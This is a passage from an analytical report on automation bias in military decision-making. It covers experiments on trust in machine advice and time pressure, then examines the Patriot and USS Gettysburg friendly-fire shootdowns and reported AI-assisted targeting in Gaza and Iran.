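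A more likely explanation is that the paper counted everyone who kept their first answer as averse. With only two possible answers, a person who was right at first and then received correct advice had no reason to switch. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, about 199 of their 229 cases of "aversion" were agreements. That leaves about 30 real refusals, or 6% of rounds. The same estimate for civilians is about 19%. Both estimates are rough, because the test rounds had a time limit and partly hidden features, so first answers were probably worse than in practice. But the published rates can't show that the two groups were equally averse, or that aversion was the bigger problem. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

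The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Cadets got 77% of practice rounds right and civilians 52%, so many civilians who switched to the machine's answer were probably giving up a guess. The difference remains when the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds with two options each measure skill poorly, since a guesser has an even chance of getting at least three right. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were widely used, and 57% were women, compared with 28% of the cadets.

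Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but concede that they can't prove it. Cadets knew more about AI than civilians, but in the statistical model people's AI background made no detectable difference to whether they followed wrong advice, which counts against the AI part of the explanation. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. The survey assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the label gave no information about how good the advice was. Kahn and colleagues see the switching as well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were trusting a claim about testing. That is usually sensible, though a manufacturer's marketing could have the same effect.

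The survey took a median of 12 minutes and earned cadets a small amount of course credit. They were not under fire, and no lives depended on their answers. People who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so the survey also couldn't test omission errors, such as a crew missing an aircraft because its system gave no alert.

### Serving officers and language models

Cadets have yet to command anyone, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and with mid-career and late-career officers. They describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They cite earlier work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that military respondents could trust AI in principle and still hold conservative views about how to use and supervise it. A 2025 experiment by Lushenko also examined trust in AI within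 the US military. Research on attitudes can help predict whether officers will accept a system, but it can't show how often they would catch its mistakes.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral decisions in a military setting, participants received advice from either a robot or a human on dilemmas such as whether to accept some deaths to prevent more. Many of those advised by the robot questioned its moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody in that group described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. People may well be warier of a machine's ethics than of its ability to recognise aircraft. But these are people's own accounts of their reasoning, which may not match how they act. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine also correctly described what they should have done.

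The aids in the identification experiments gave scripted messages or one-word verdicts, so the results are only indirect evidence about advice from language models. These models can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often look plausible instead of obviously broken. An officer who reads that a vehicle is a missile launcher "because of the raised tube behind the cab" has something specific to check, which a bare label doesn't provide. But the officer may also take the explanation as a sign that somebody has already checked. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that overly simple or demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

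## What does time pressure do to the checking of machine advice?

A machine's advice usually arrives at once, but checking it takes time, so people under a deadline tend to cut the checking first. For example, an officer might have six minutes to deal with ten recommended targets. Accepting all ten would take a few seconds, but if a proper check takes two minutes, the officer could complete only three.

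Hurried people are usually less accurate, with or without an aid, because they look at less of the evidence. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), people searched X-ray images that they uncovered bit by bit. When time was short, they uncovered less of the images that contained no target. With no target to find, the searcher has to decide when to stop, and does so sooner under a deadline.

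An aid makes it even easier for people to stop, because it shows a complete answer from the start, while a person without one who runs out of time has only half-finished work. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) describes such advice as an anchor, meaning a first answer that people adjust as they think. People in a hurry may stop adjusting too soon.

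### The cost of skipped checks

Suppose an aid is wrong in 10% of cases, and a completed check catches 80% of its errors. If people accept whatever they don't check, then:

wrong decisions = 10% × (1 − 0.8 × share of cases checked)

If users check the aid's advice in every case, 2% of decisions are wrong. If the deadline lets them check only 30% of cases, 7.6% are wrong, nearly four times as many, although the aid is no worse.

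This assumes that checks never overturn correct advice, but they sometimes do. Because the aid is right in 90% of cases, even a small rate of false corrections can introduce a significant number of errors.

| Share of cases checked | Wrong decisions if checks never overturn correct advice | If they overturn 5% of it | If they overturn 10% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 6.5% | 11.0% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
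| None | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If checkers overturn more than about 9% of correct advice, checking does more harm than good, and a deadline that prevents it improves the results. Checkers could realistically overturn that much. Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying an AI's advice and showing it selectively can make people rely less on wrong advice, but that they also disregard correct advice more often.

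The example also assumes that people randomly choose which cases to check, but an experienced officer would pick the suspicious ones. If the 30% of cases the officer checks contain 60% of the aid's errors, and the checks overturn no correct advice, 5.2% of decisions are wrong instead of 7.6%.

### Experiments that shorten the time

Swaroop and colleagues asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per puzzle. When the second timer ran out, its numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened.

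The accuracy scores below give half a point for an inferior medicine. "Overreliance" is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

| | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers | Overreliance without timers | Overreliance with timers | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | none | none | 86 and 44 |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 76 and 41 |
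| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 79 and 55 |

When the advice came first, the timers made people follow substantially more bad recommendations, but their accuracy barely fell. Accuracy fell far more among people working alone, so the aid added 0.11 to accuracy without timers and 0.23 with them. People used the aid more under time pressure, and overall they were right to, because most of its advice was good and their unaided work had become less accurate.

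However, accuracy per puzzle doesn't show the total number of mistakes. People who saw the advice first got through roughly 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with timers and 16 without. With timers, they gained many more points in total, but they also lost about twice as many through mistakes as without timers. If each mistake is a strike on the wrong building, the extra correct decisions don't cancel it out.

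Other experiments found different effects. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Cao, Gomez and Huang gave people spatial puzzles and counting tasks. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers varied the time for each step separately. Shortening the first step had different effects in different tasks, but people were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time for the final decision.

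The order in which people saw the machine's answer and formed their own may explain much of this conflict. Under a deadline, people seem to keep whichever answer they already have. In the alien experiment, that was often the machine's answer. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, it was always the person's own, and considering a change took time.

The order of advice and inspection also mattered in a luggage-screening test reported in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020). People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, and worked alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, people performed worse with the shorter time whether they had an aid or not. When the advice came after the inspection, only those working alone performed worse with the shorter time. In that case the deadline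 limited the time for inspecting the X-ray but not for weighing the advice, so the aid could make up for what a hurried screener had missed.

Time pressure didn't improve overall performance in either of Rieger and Manzey's experiments, and people and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. Rieger and Manzey had also considered whether a deadline might help by stopping people from overruling a good aid when it is right, which often makes them do worse than the aid would alone.

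In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft used a task closer to military work, in which people chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Participants noticed fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). So in some tasks, time pressure does make people worse at telling good advice from bad.

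Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. Participants attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong and 60% where it posed a moral dilemma. The researchers reported no effect of the time limit or the AI on these decisions. But they measured how often participants attacked, not how often they followed wrong advice, so they could have missed a change in checking. Participants felt slightly less responsible with AI advice than without it (69 versus 75 on a scale from −100 to 100) and under the shorter time limit than the longer one (71 versus 73).

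### Did a 30-second limit triple the odds of following a wrong AI?

*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in the Stanford Daily, applied a University of Pennsylvania experiment to war. Gupta wrote that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. The figure is in the original paper, but tripled odds don't mean that people followed the AI three times as often.

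Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people reasoning problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. About half the participants had 30 seconds per problem, and the rest had no limit. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 74.6% of the time without a limit and 72.3% with one. They followed its right answers 80.3% of the time without a limit and 67.4% with one. So there was no sign in this experiment that the limit made people follow wrong advice more often.

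The tripling comes from a later analysis that pooled three experiments. Shaw and Nave sorted the cases in which people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer by what happened next. The figures in the first column below are approximate because they are calculated backwards from the changes Shaw and Nave report.

| When the chatbot was wrong, people... | Without a time limit | With a 30-second limit |
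|---|---|---|
| followed it | 76% | 80% |
| rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
| rejected it and still answered wrongly | 6% | 14% |

Without a time limit, about four people followed the chatbot for every one who corrected it. With the limit, about 13 did, so the odds roughly tripled. The ratio rose mainly because fewer people found the right answer. The share who followed the chatbot rose by only about four percentage points on this measure and fell slightly on the other. The estimate is also very imprecise, since the true change in the odds could plausibly be a factor of anywhere from 1.03 to 9.9.

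The time limit clearly changed what happened after people rejected wrong advice. About 70% of them then gave another wrong answer, compared with about a quarter when there was no limit. Checking advice involves noticing that it is wrong and then working out what is right, and the deadline mostly harmed the second step. How much this matters for a military staff depends on the choice they face. An officer who doubts that a building is a barracks can decline to strike it, but one who doubts the advice about which of two aircraft is attacking still has to pick one.

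Like Swaroop and colleagues, Shaw and Nave found that people without an aid did worse under time pressure. When no chatbot was available, accuracy was 47% without a time limit and 33% with one. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice scored 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong, so a hurried person could gain or lose a lot depending on the quality of the aid.

### Why laboratory deadlines differ from combat

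Participants in these experiments could see how much time was left, or at least knew the limit. But a ship's captain has to estimate when an approaching aircraft could attack, and his estimate depends on what he thinks the aircraft is. He may have a minute if it is a fighter and no deadline if it is an airliner, but he can find out which it is only by checking.

The experiments were also short. Swaroop and colleagues' participants took a median of 37 minutes to complete the session, and nobody did the task through a twelve-hour night shift or over several weeks. A tired analyst may skip checks even with plenty of time, so extending the deadline might help less than the experiments suggest. Long experience could instead improve checking by teaching operators which alerts need a second look. None of these experiments can separate the effects of fatigue and experience.

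Most participants were members of the public, and their mistakes cost them at most a small bonus. In combat, fear could make a crew more careful or narrow its attention to the threat. It could also change which mistake the crew prefers to make, since a missed missile might kill them and a false alarm would kill somebody else. The error rates therefore shouldn't be used to predict how often a warship's crew or a targeting cell would err. The effect of showing advice first is more likely to carry over, because it depends on how people use a ready-made answer and not on the particular puzzle, but only experiments with trained crews could confirm this.

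### Haste that the enemy imposes and haste that a plan imposes

Some deadlines are outside a commander's control. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 83 seconds. If an interceptor needs 40 of those seconds to launch and reach the missile, the crew has about 43 seconds to check the machine's advice before it is too late to stop the missile. In that situation, following a generally reliable aid without a full check may be the best policy, as the results with the alien puzzles suggest.

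A plan or quota can create the same time pressure even when the target isn't going anywhere. Suppose a review team using the aid from the example above can complete 48 ten-minute checks in an eight-hour shift. If the plan assigns the team 48 recommendations, it checks them all and gets about one wrong. If the plan assigns 160, the team can check only 30% and gets about 12 wrong. The commander could avoid most of those mistakes by asking for fewer targets, adding reviewers or taking three more shifts. Commanders have similar choices about much of the pace of a planned air campaign, such as the American one against Iran in 2026, and about the pressure from a queue that a faster search tool has created.

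Many cases fall in between. A mobile launcher that will leave in 20 minutes sets a real deadline for hitting it, but the commander can still choose to let it go, at the risk that it fires on a town the next day. The staff can judge whether to hurry by asking what would happen if they took ten more minutes. They have reason to hurry if a ship would be hit, but if they would miss the day's total, they have reason to change the total.

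People may also hurry more than a plan requires. The 60-second timer in the alien experiment was only a recommendation, yet people who saw the AI's advice first averaged 41 seconds per puzzle. An order to process targets "as quickly as possible" could have a similar effect, even if the commander would have accepted a slower pace.

People may not resume checking as soon as a deadline is relaxed. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Their overreliance on advice shown first didn't rise significantly under time pressure (0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them), probably because people who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it was removed. If staff officers do the same, a targeting cell that rushes through the first days of a war may keep skipping checks after the urgent targets are gone.

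More time also does not guarantee a good check. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical records by Levy and colleagues, in which people spent longer on cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong but were still less accurate on them. They may have sensed a problem without being able to identify it. A targeting officer with an extra hour but no new image of the site could be in the same position.

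## What went wrong in automated air defence after 1988?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In both cases the software reported an enemy missile that didn't exist, whereas the Vincennes's computers had correctly recorded the altitude of the airliner its crew misjudged. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which carries Aegis as Vincennes did, shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. The cruiser's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had failed, and the people on watch didn't know.

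### A Tornado that met the definition of a missile

In the 2003 war, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the accident that followed.

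The Patriot software classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The battery's screen then showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the crew. The crew interrogated the track by IFF and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their missile hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

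The crew's IFF check added almost nothing, because the computer had already counted the aircraft's failure to reply as a sign of a missile. Calling a headquarters that knew which aircraft were due back would have been a better test. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that with a wider picture the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

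The Tornado's encrypted IFF reply, Mode 4, worked when ground staff tested it before the engines started. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Pilots had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew theirs had failed. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, although the codes would have helped only if the fault had left the Tornado able to answer in Mode 1.

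According to the Ministry of Defence, if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So waiting might have saved the aircraft, even if nobody had checked anything. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a real missile could have destroyed their radar and killed them while they waited.

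### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board puts the ratio at 4,000 friends for every enemy. With so few enemies, even a low error rate produces a large share of false alerts, as with the imaginary filter that sorted 10,000 contacts.

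The table assumes that the software recognised all nine real missiles.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False missiles | Share of missile alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The third row matches the two shootdowns, though the software may have raised other false alerts that nobody fired on. The board also notes that the coalition had about 60 Patriot units, so one flight could pass several of them. It puts the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. Even software that was wrong about only one sighting in a million could therefore have caused a couple of shootdowns.

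The Defense Science Board thought that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, fewer than 1% of the alerts would have been false, and a crew would have been right to believe nearly all of them. The crew that shot down the Tornado had learned the same trust in the software but was fighting a war with very few missiles. Their alert was for an anti-radiation missile, and it was probably even less likely to be real than other alerts, since neither official summary mentions a single real missile of that type.

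### A missile track with no missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot units fired. They ordered the units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode, in which the crew can only veto a launch, but it could not shoot. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley explains how this precaution failed. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and studied the shootdowns for the Army.

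Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that wasn't there. At battalion headquarters, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Near the supposed target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to search for a missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

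The Defense Science Board lists IFF first among the faults behind the Patriot accidents. The board says that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and that the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. But by Hawley's account, even a perfect transponder might not have saved the F/A-18, because the track didn't come from the aircraft. The board's summary instead describes a shot at an aircraft that Patriot had classified as a ballistic missile, and adds that the data are often too thin to establish exact causes. Hawley's account is much more detailed, but part of it, such as what the officer intended, rests on testimony.

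In a third incident, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery. According to Fox News, a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which then bombed a radar. The Defense Science Board, in its one sentence on the incident, says that the battery was believed to be an enemy missile site. So the battery and the aircraft were each misidentified, and a battery that wrongly treated a friendly aircraft as a target could provoke an attack on itself.

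### Did the crews trust the system too much?

Hawley traces the problem with Patriot's automation to long before 2003. Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft and objects are easier to confuse. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley says that the Army came out of the war overconfident, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and then reduced the training and experience level of its crews.

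Hawley describes the remaining training as rote drills, a criticism the Army's own board of inquiry also made. Crews learned to carry out procedures correctly but got little practice in deciding when the system was wrong. They also spent most of their time waiting. Major General Michael Vane, whose question prompted Hawley's study, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules on human control.

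According to both official summaries, the Army trained crews to trust the system, but the summaries give less support to the idea that trust was the main cause. The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and trust is only part of one of them, firing doctrine and training. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. A sceptical crew would have seen the same symbol, received no IFF reply and had the same minute to decide. Students in the laboratory who followed a faulty monitor had accurate gauges beside it, but this crew had nothing comparable.

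Trust explains the F/A-18 shootdown even less well. The officer at headquarters was hesitating, but he lost the pause he wanted because he misunderstood what the machine would do next. His error was more like pressing the wrong pedal in a car than believing a faulty speedometer. Hawley treats it mainly as a design problem, because Patriot gave operators few chances to influence an automatic engagement. The Army board blamed the officer and recommended a reprimand, on the grounds that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. The board's argument isn't absurd, since an operator could abort a missile in flight, but it assumes that someone who didn't expect a launch could recognise the mistake within seconds.

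Hawley's claim to foresight also needs some caution. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the automatic mode, and an Army investigator later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". But the laboratory published the paper only in 2005, after the accidents. Hawley concedes that specialists like him can predict which kinds of error will occur much better than when or how often. His warning therefore gave the Army a reason to be careful, but no way to calculate how much speed to give up.

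Distrust of automation can also do harm. After the second shootdown the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's use, barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to ask, so Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. By then, Patriot units had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Hawley accepts that crews need a high level of automation against a mass attack, and that crews who interfere too much could be overwhelmed.

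The inquiry and Hawley also appear to disagree about whether the crews were competent. The Ministry of Defence calls the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, while Hawley calls Patriot training inadequate. Both can be right, because the crew had completed a course that concentrated on generic threats and taught little about false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. Excessive trust in the computer probably explains why the crew didn't wait, but not why the computer was wrong or why the crew had so little other information.

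### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. The ship was running air defence for the carrier group, which was under attack by drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The crew of the first jet ejected moments before the missile struck, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Navy published its investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out.

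Ships and aircraft share their positions over a data link called Link 16. According to Marine Corps Times (2025), the link had been unreliable for weeks and was down that evening for about three hours, until shortly after 9 p.m. GMT. The shooting began at 11:25. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Gettysburg also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, until shortly before the launches, and that the radar aircraft overhead had problems too.

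Poor planning made these gaps more dangerous. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The plan for protecting the carrier's aircraft never reached all the units involved. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the group, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Later, observers on Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, anything still flying towards the carrier would have been suspicious.

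Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had several intermittent faults. Some replies stayed on the display after they were out of date, some encrypted replies never appeared, and the system sometimes failed to match replies with radar data shared by other units. As a result, the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had just taken over in the control room and didn't know about the malfunction.

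An unanswered IFF call is much weaker evidence of a threat when the equipment is faulty. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten friendly aircraft approach for every enemy missile. If working IFF shows a reply from 98% of friends, there are 0.2 silent friends for every silent missile, so a silent contact has a 17% chance of being friendly. If a fault cuts the replies shown to 50%, there are five silent friends for every silent missile, and the chance rises to 83%. The symbol on the screen is the same in both cases, which is why it mattered so much that nobody had told the new shift about the fault.

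The Navy later found that the IFF software problem wasn't limited to cruisers. One of its officers told reporters that it existed "across the board", and the Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown.

**Fatigue** is the least supported explanation. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to problems with training and teamwork and doesn't mention tiredness. TWZ reports that the early Houthi response put extra stress on the crews, but that doesn't show that the people on watch in Gettysburg's control room were tired. The shift change mattered because the new team lacked information that even a rested crew would have needed.

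**Decisions.** Investigators blamed the captain most, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense (2025). They judged it wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situation awareness, partly because of earlier decisions beyond his control, and that his team couldn't help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command cites a "lack of forceful backup", meaning subordinates didn't challenge the mistake firmly enough.

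Some of the missing information was visible elsewhere. At 11:25 the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly blue tracks where the supposed missile was. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The watch officer responsible did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Because Gettysburg launched both missiles within about a minute, even a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet and perhaps the second. But the delay would have mattered more if the ship had also fired at a third F/A-18 it had targeted.

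Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Patriot crew had trusted a computer that positively identified a missile. Gettysburg's crew instead had to trust that their computer would have shown a friendly aircraft if there had been one, which is the assumption behind an omission error.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the machine's classification wrong? | Did the display leave out something available? | Did anyone have time to check? |
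|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No, a crew member supplied the F-14 label | The large screens left out altitude, but the consoles showed it | A few minutes, during a gun battle |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes, it classed an aircraft as a missile | Yes, the battery lacked the wider air picture | About one minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes, it reported a missile that didn't exist | Unclear | Commanders created a pause, but an order ended it by accident |
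| F/A-18, 2024 | It failed to mark a friend, and the crew took the jet for a missile | Yes, another display showed friendly tracks | Little before firing, but hours to check the equipment |

The software was clearly wrong in only two of the four cases, both involving Patriot. A more accurate classifier could have saved those aircraft, but it would not have corrected the label that a Vincennes crew member supplied. On Gettysburg the problem was the data reaching the software, and even a better classifier could have made the same mistake when replies were missing.

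Missing information was a more common problem. In at least three cases, a nearby person or system had evidence against firing that didn't reach the person who decided, though for different reasons. The adviser on Vincennes could have looked at his own console, but the Patriot crew had no way to see the wider picture, so it would be unfair to blame their mistake on inattention.

Lack of time in the final minute also only partly explains these errors. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about 60 seconds, but the definition of a missile was too broad and the Mode 1 codes were missing before the aircraft appeared on the screen. On Gettysburg, more than two hours passed between the return of Link 16 and the first launch, which was long enough to count the aircraft still in the air and to tell the next shift that IFF was faulty.

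## What went wrong with AI-assisted intelligence and targeting?

A Patriot crew had about a minute to judge a symbol on a screen, but the staff who choose buildings and people to attack usually have hours or days, and can look for evidence their software hasn't shown them. In Gaza, in Iran and in an episode involving a Chinese ship, such staff still acted, or nearly acted, on information that was wrong or that nobody had properly checked. The public evidence is much thinner than for USS Vincennes. No government has published an investigation into any of these cases, and most of the detail comes from anonymous officials.

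### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army says openly that it finds targets in Gaza with the Gospel, a program that recommends buildings and other structures. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

A second program, Lavender, marks people. Most of what is public about it comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored Gaza's residents by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found the program about 90% accurate and approved its wide use. After that,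 the officers said, they often spent only about 20 seconds checking a junior suspect, mainly to confirm that he was a man.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, 20 officers would need about 39 shifts apiece. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had little or no connection to an armed group. Checking a suspect's sex would catch only the errors that involved women. It would miss the error if a fighter had given his phone to his brother and the program marked the brother.

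The army rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian printed in April 2024. It said that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about words, since a database that scores people could fit both descriptions. But the army's denial that it makes such predictions is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which the Guardian also reported. In the lecture, a colonel in Israeli military intelligence described a program that started from known militants and searched for similar people. He said that the army had used it in 2021 and that people made the final decisions.

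The 20-second figure is also open to question. Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post's *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (2024) that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. If officers followed that rule, some checking took place before the 20 seconds started. Abraham's sources described their own work, mostly in the early weeks, and their figure may not hold for the whole war or for senior targets. The army told Dwoskin that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. It hasn't published the sample or any record of review times, so outsiders can't test either account.

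Automation bias probably explains less of what went wrong in Gaza than the 20-second reviews suggest. An officer who believes that a program is wrong one time in ten, and approves its output because commanders have accepted that rate, is carrying out a policy rather than overestimating the program. The officers also told Abraham that the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and that it often attacked suspects at home, where their families were.

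A rough calculation shows how much that rule could matter. Suppose the army bombs the homes of 100 men whom Lavender has marked, ten of them wrongly, and every strike kills 15 bystanders. The strikes kill 1,510 civilians: 1,500 bystanders and the ten wrongly marked men. A perfect program would have prevented ten of the strikes and saved 160 civilians, or about 11%. Real strikes didn't all reach the limit, so the totals are only illustrative. But as long as wrongly marked men have about as many people around them as rightly marked ones, most of the civilian deaths come from the rule on bystanders rather than from mistaken identity.

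Without AI the army could have adopted the same rule, but it would have had far fewer names to apply it to. If the officers' account is right, the software mainly removed a shortage of targets that had limited the bombing.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Trump administration at first suggested that Iranian forces were responsible. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't possess, according to Zee News. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

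Counts of the dead vary. Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives more than 165, and Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) gives 168. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports Iranian claims of 168 to 180 deaths, and quotes an Iranian-American journalist who said in March that nobody outside the regime had confirmed the numbers.

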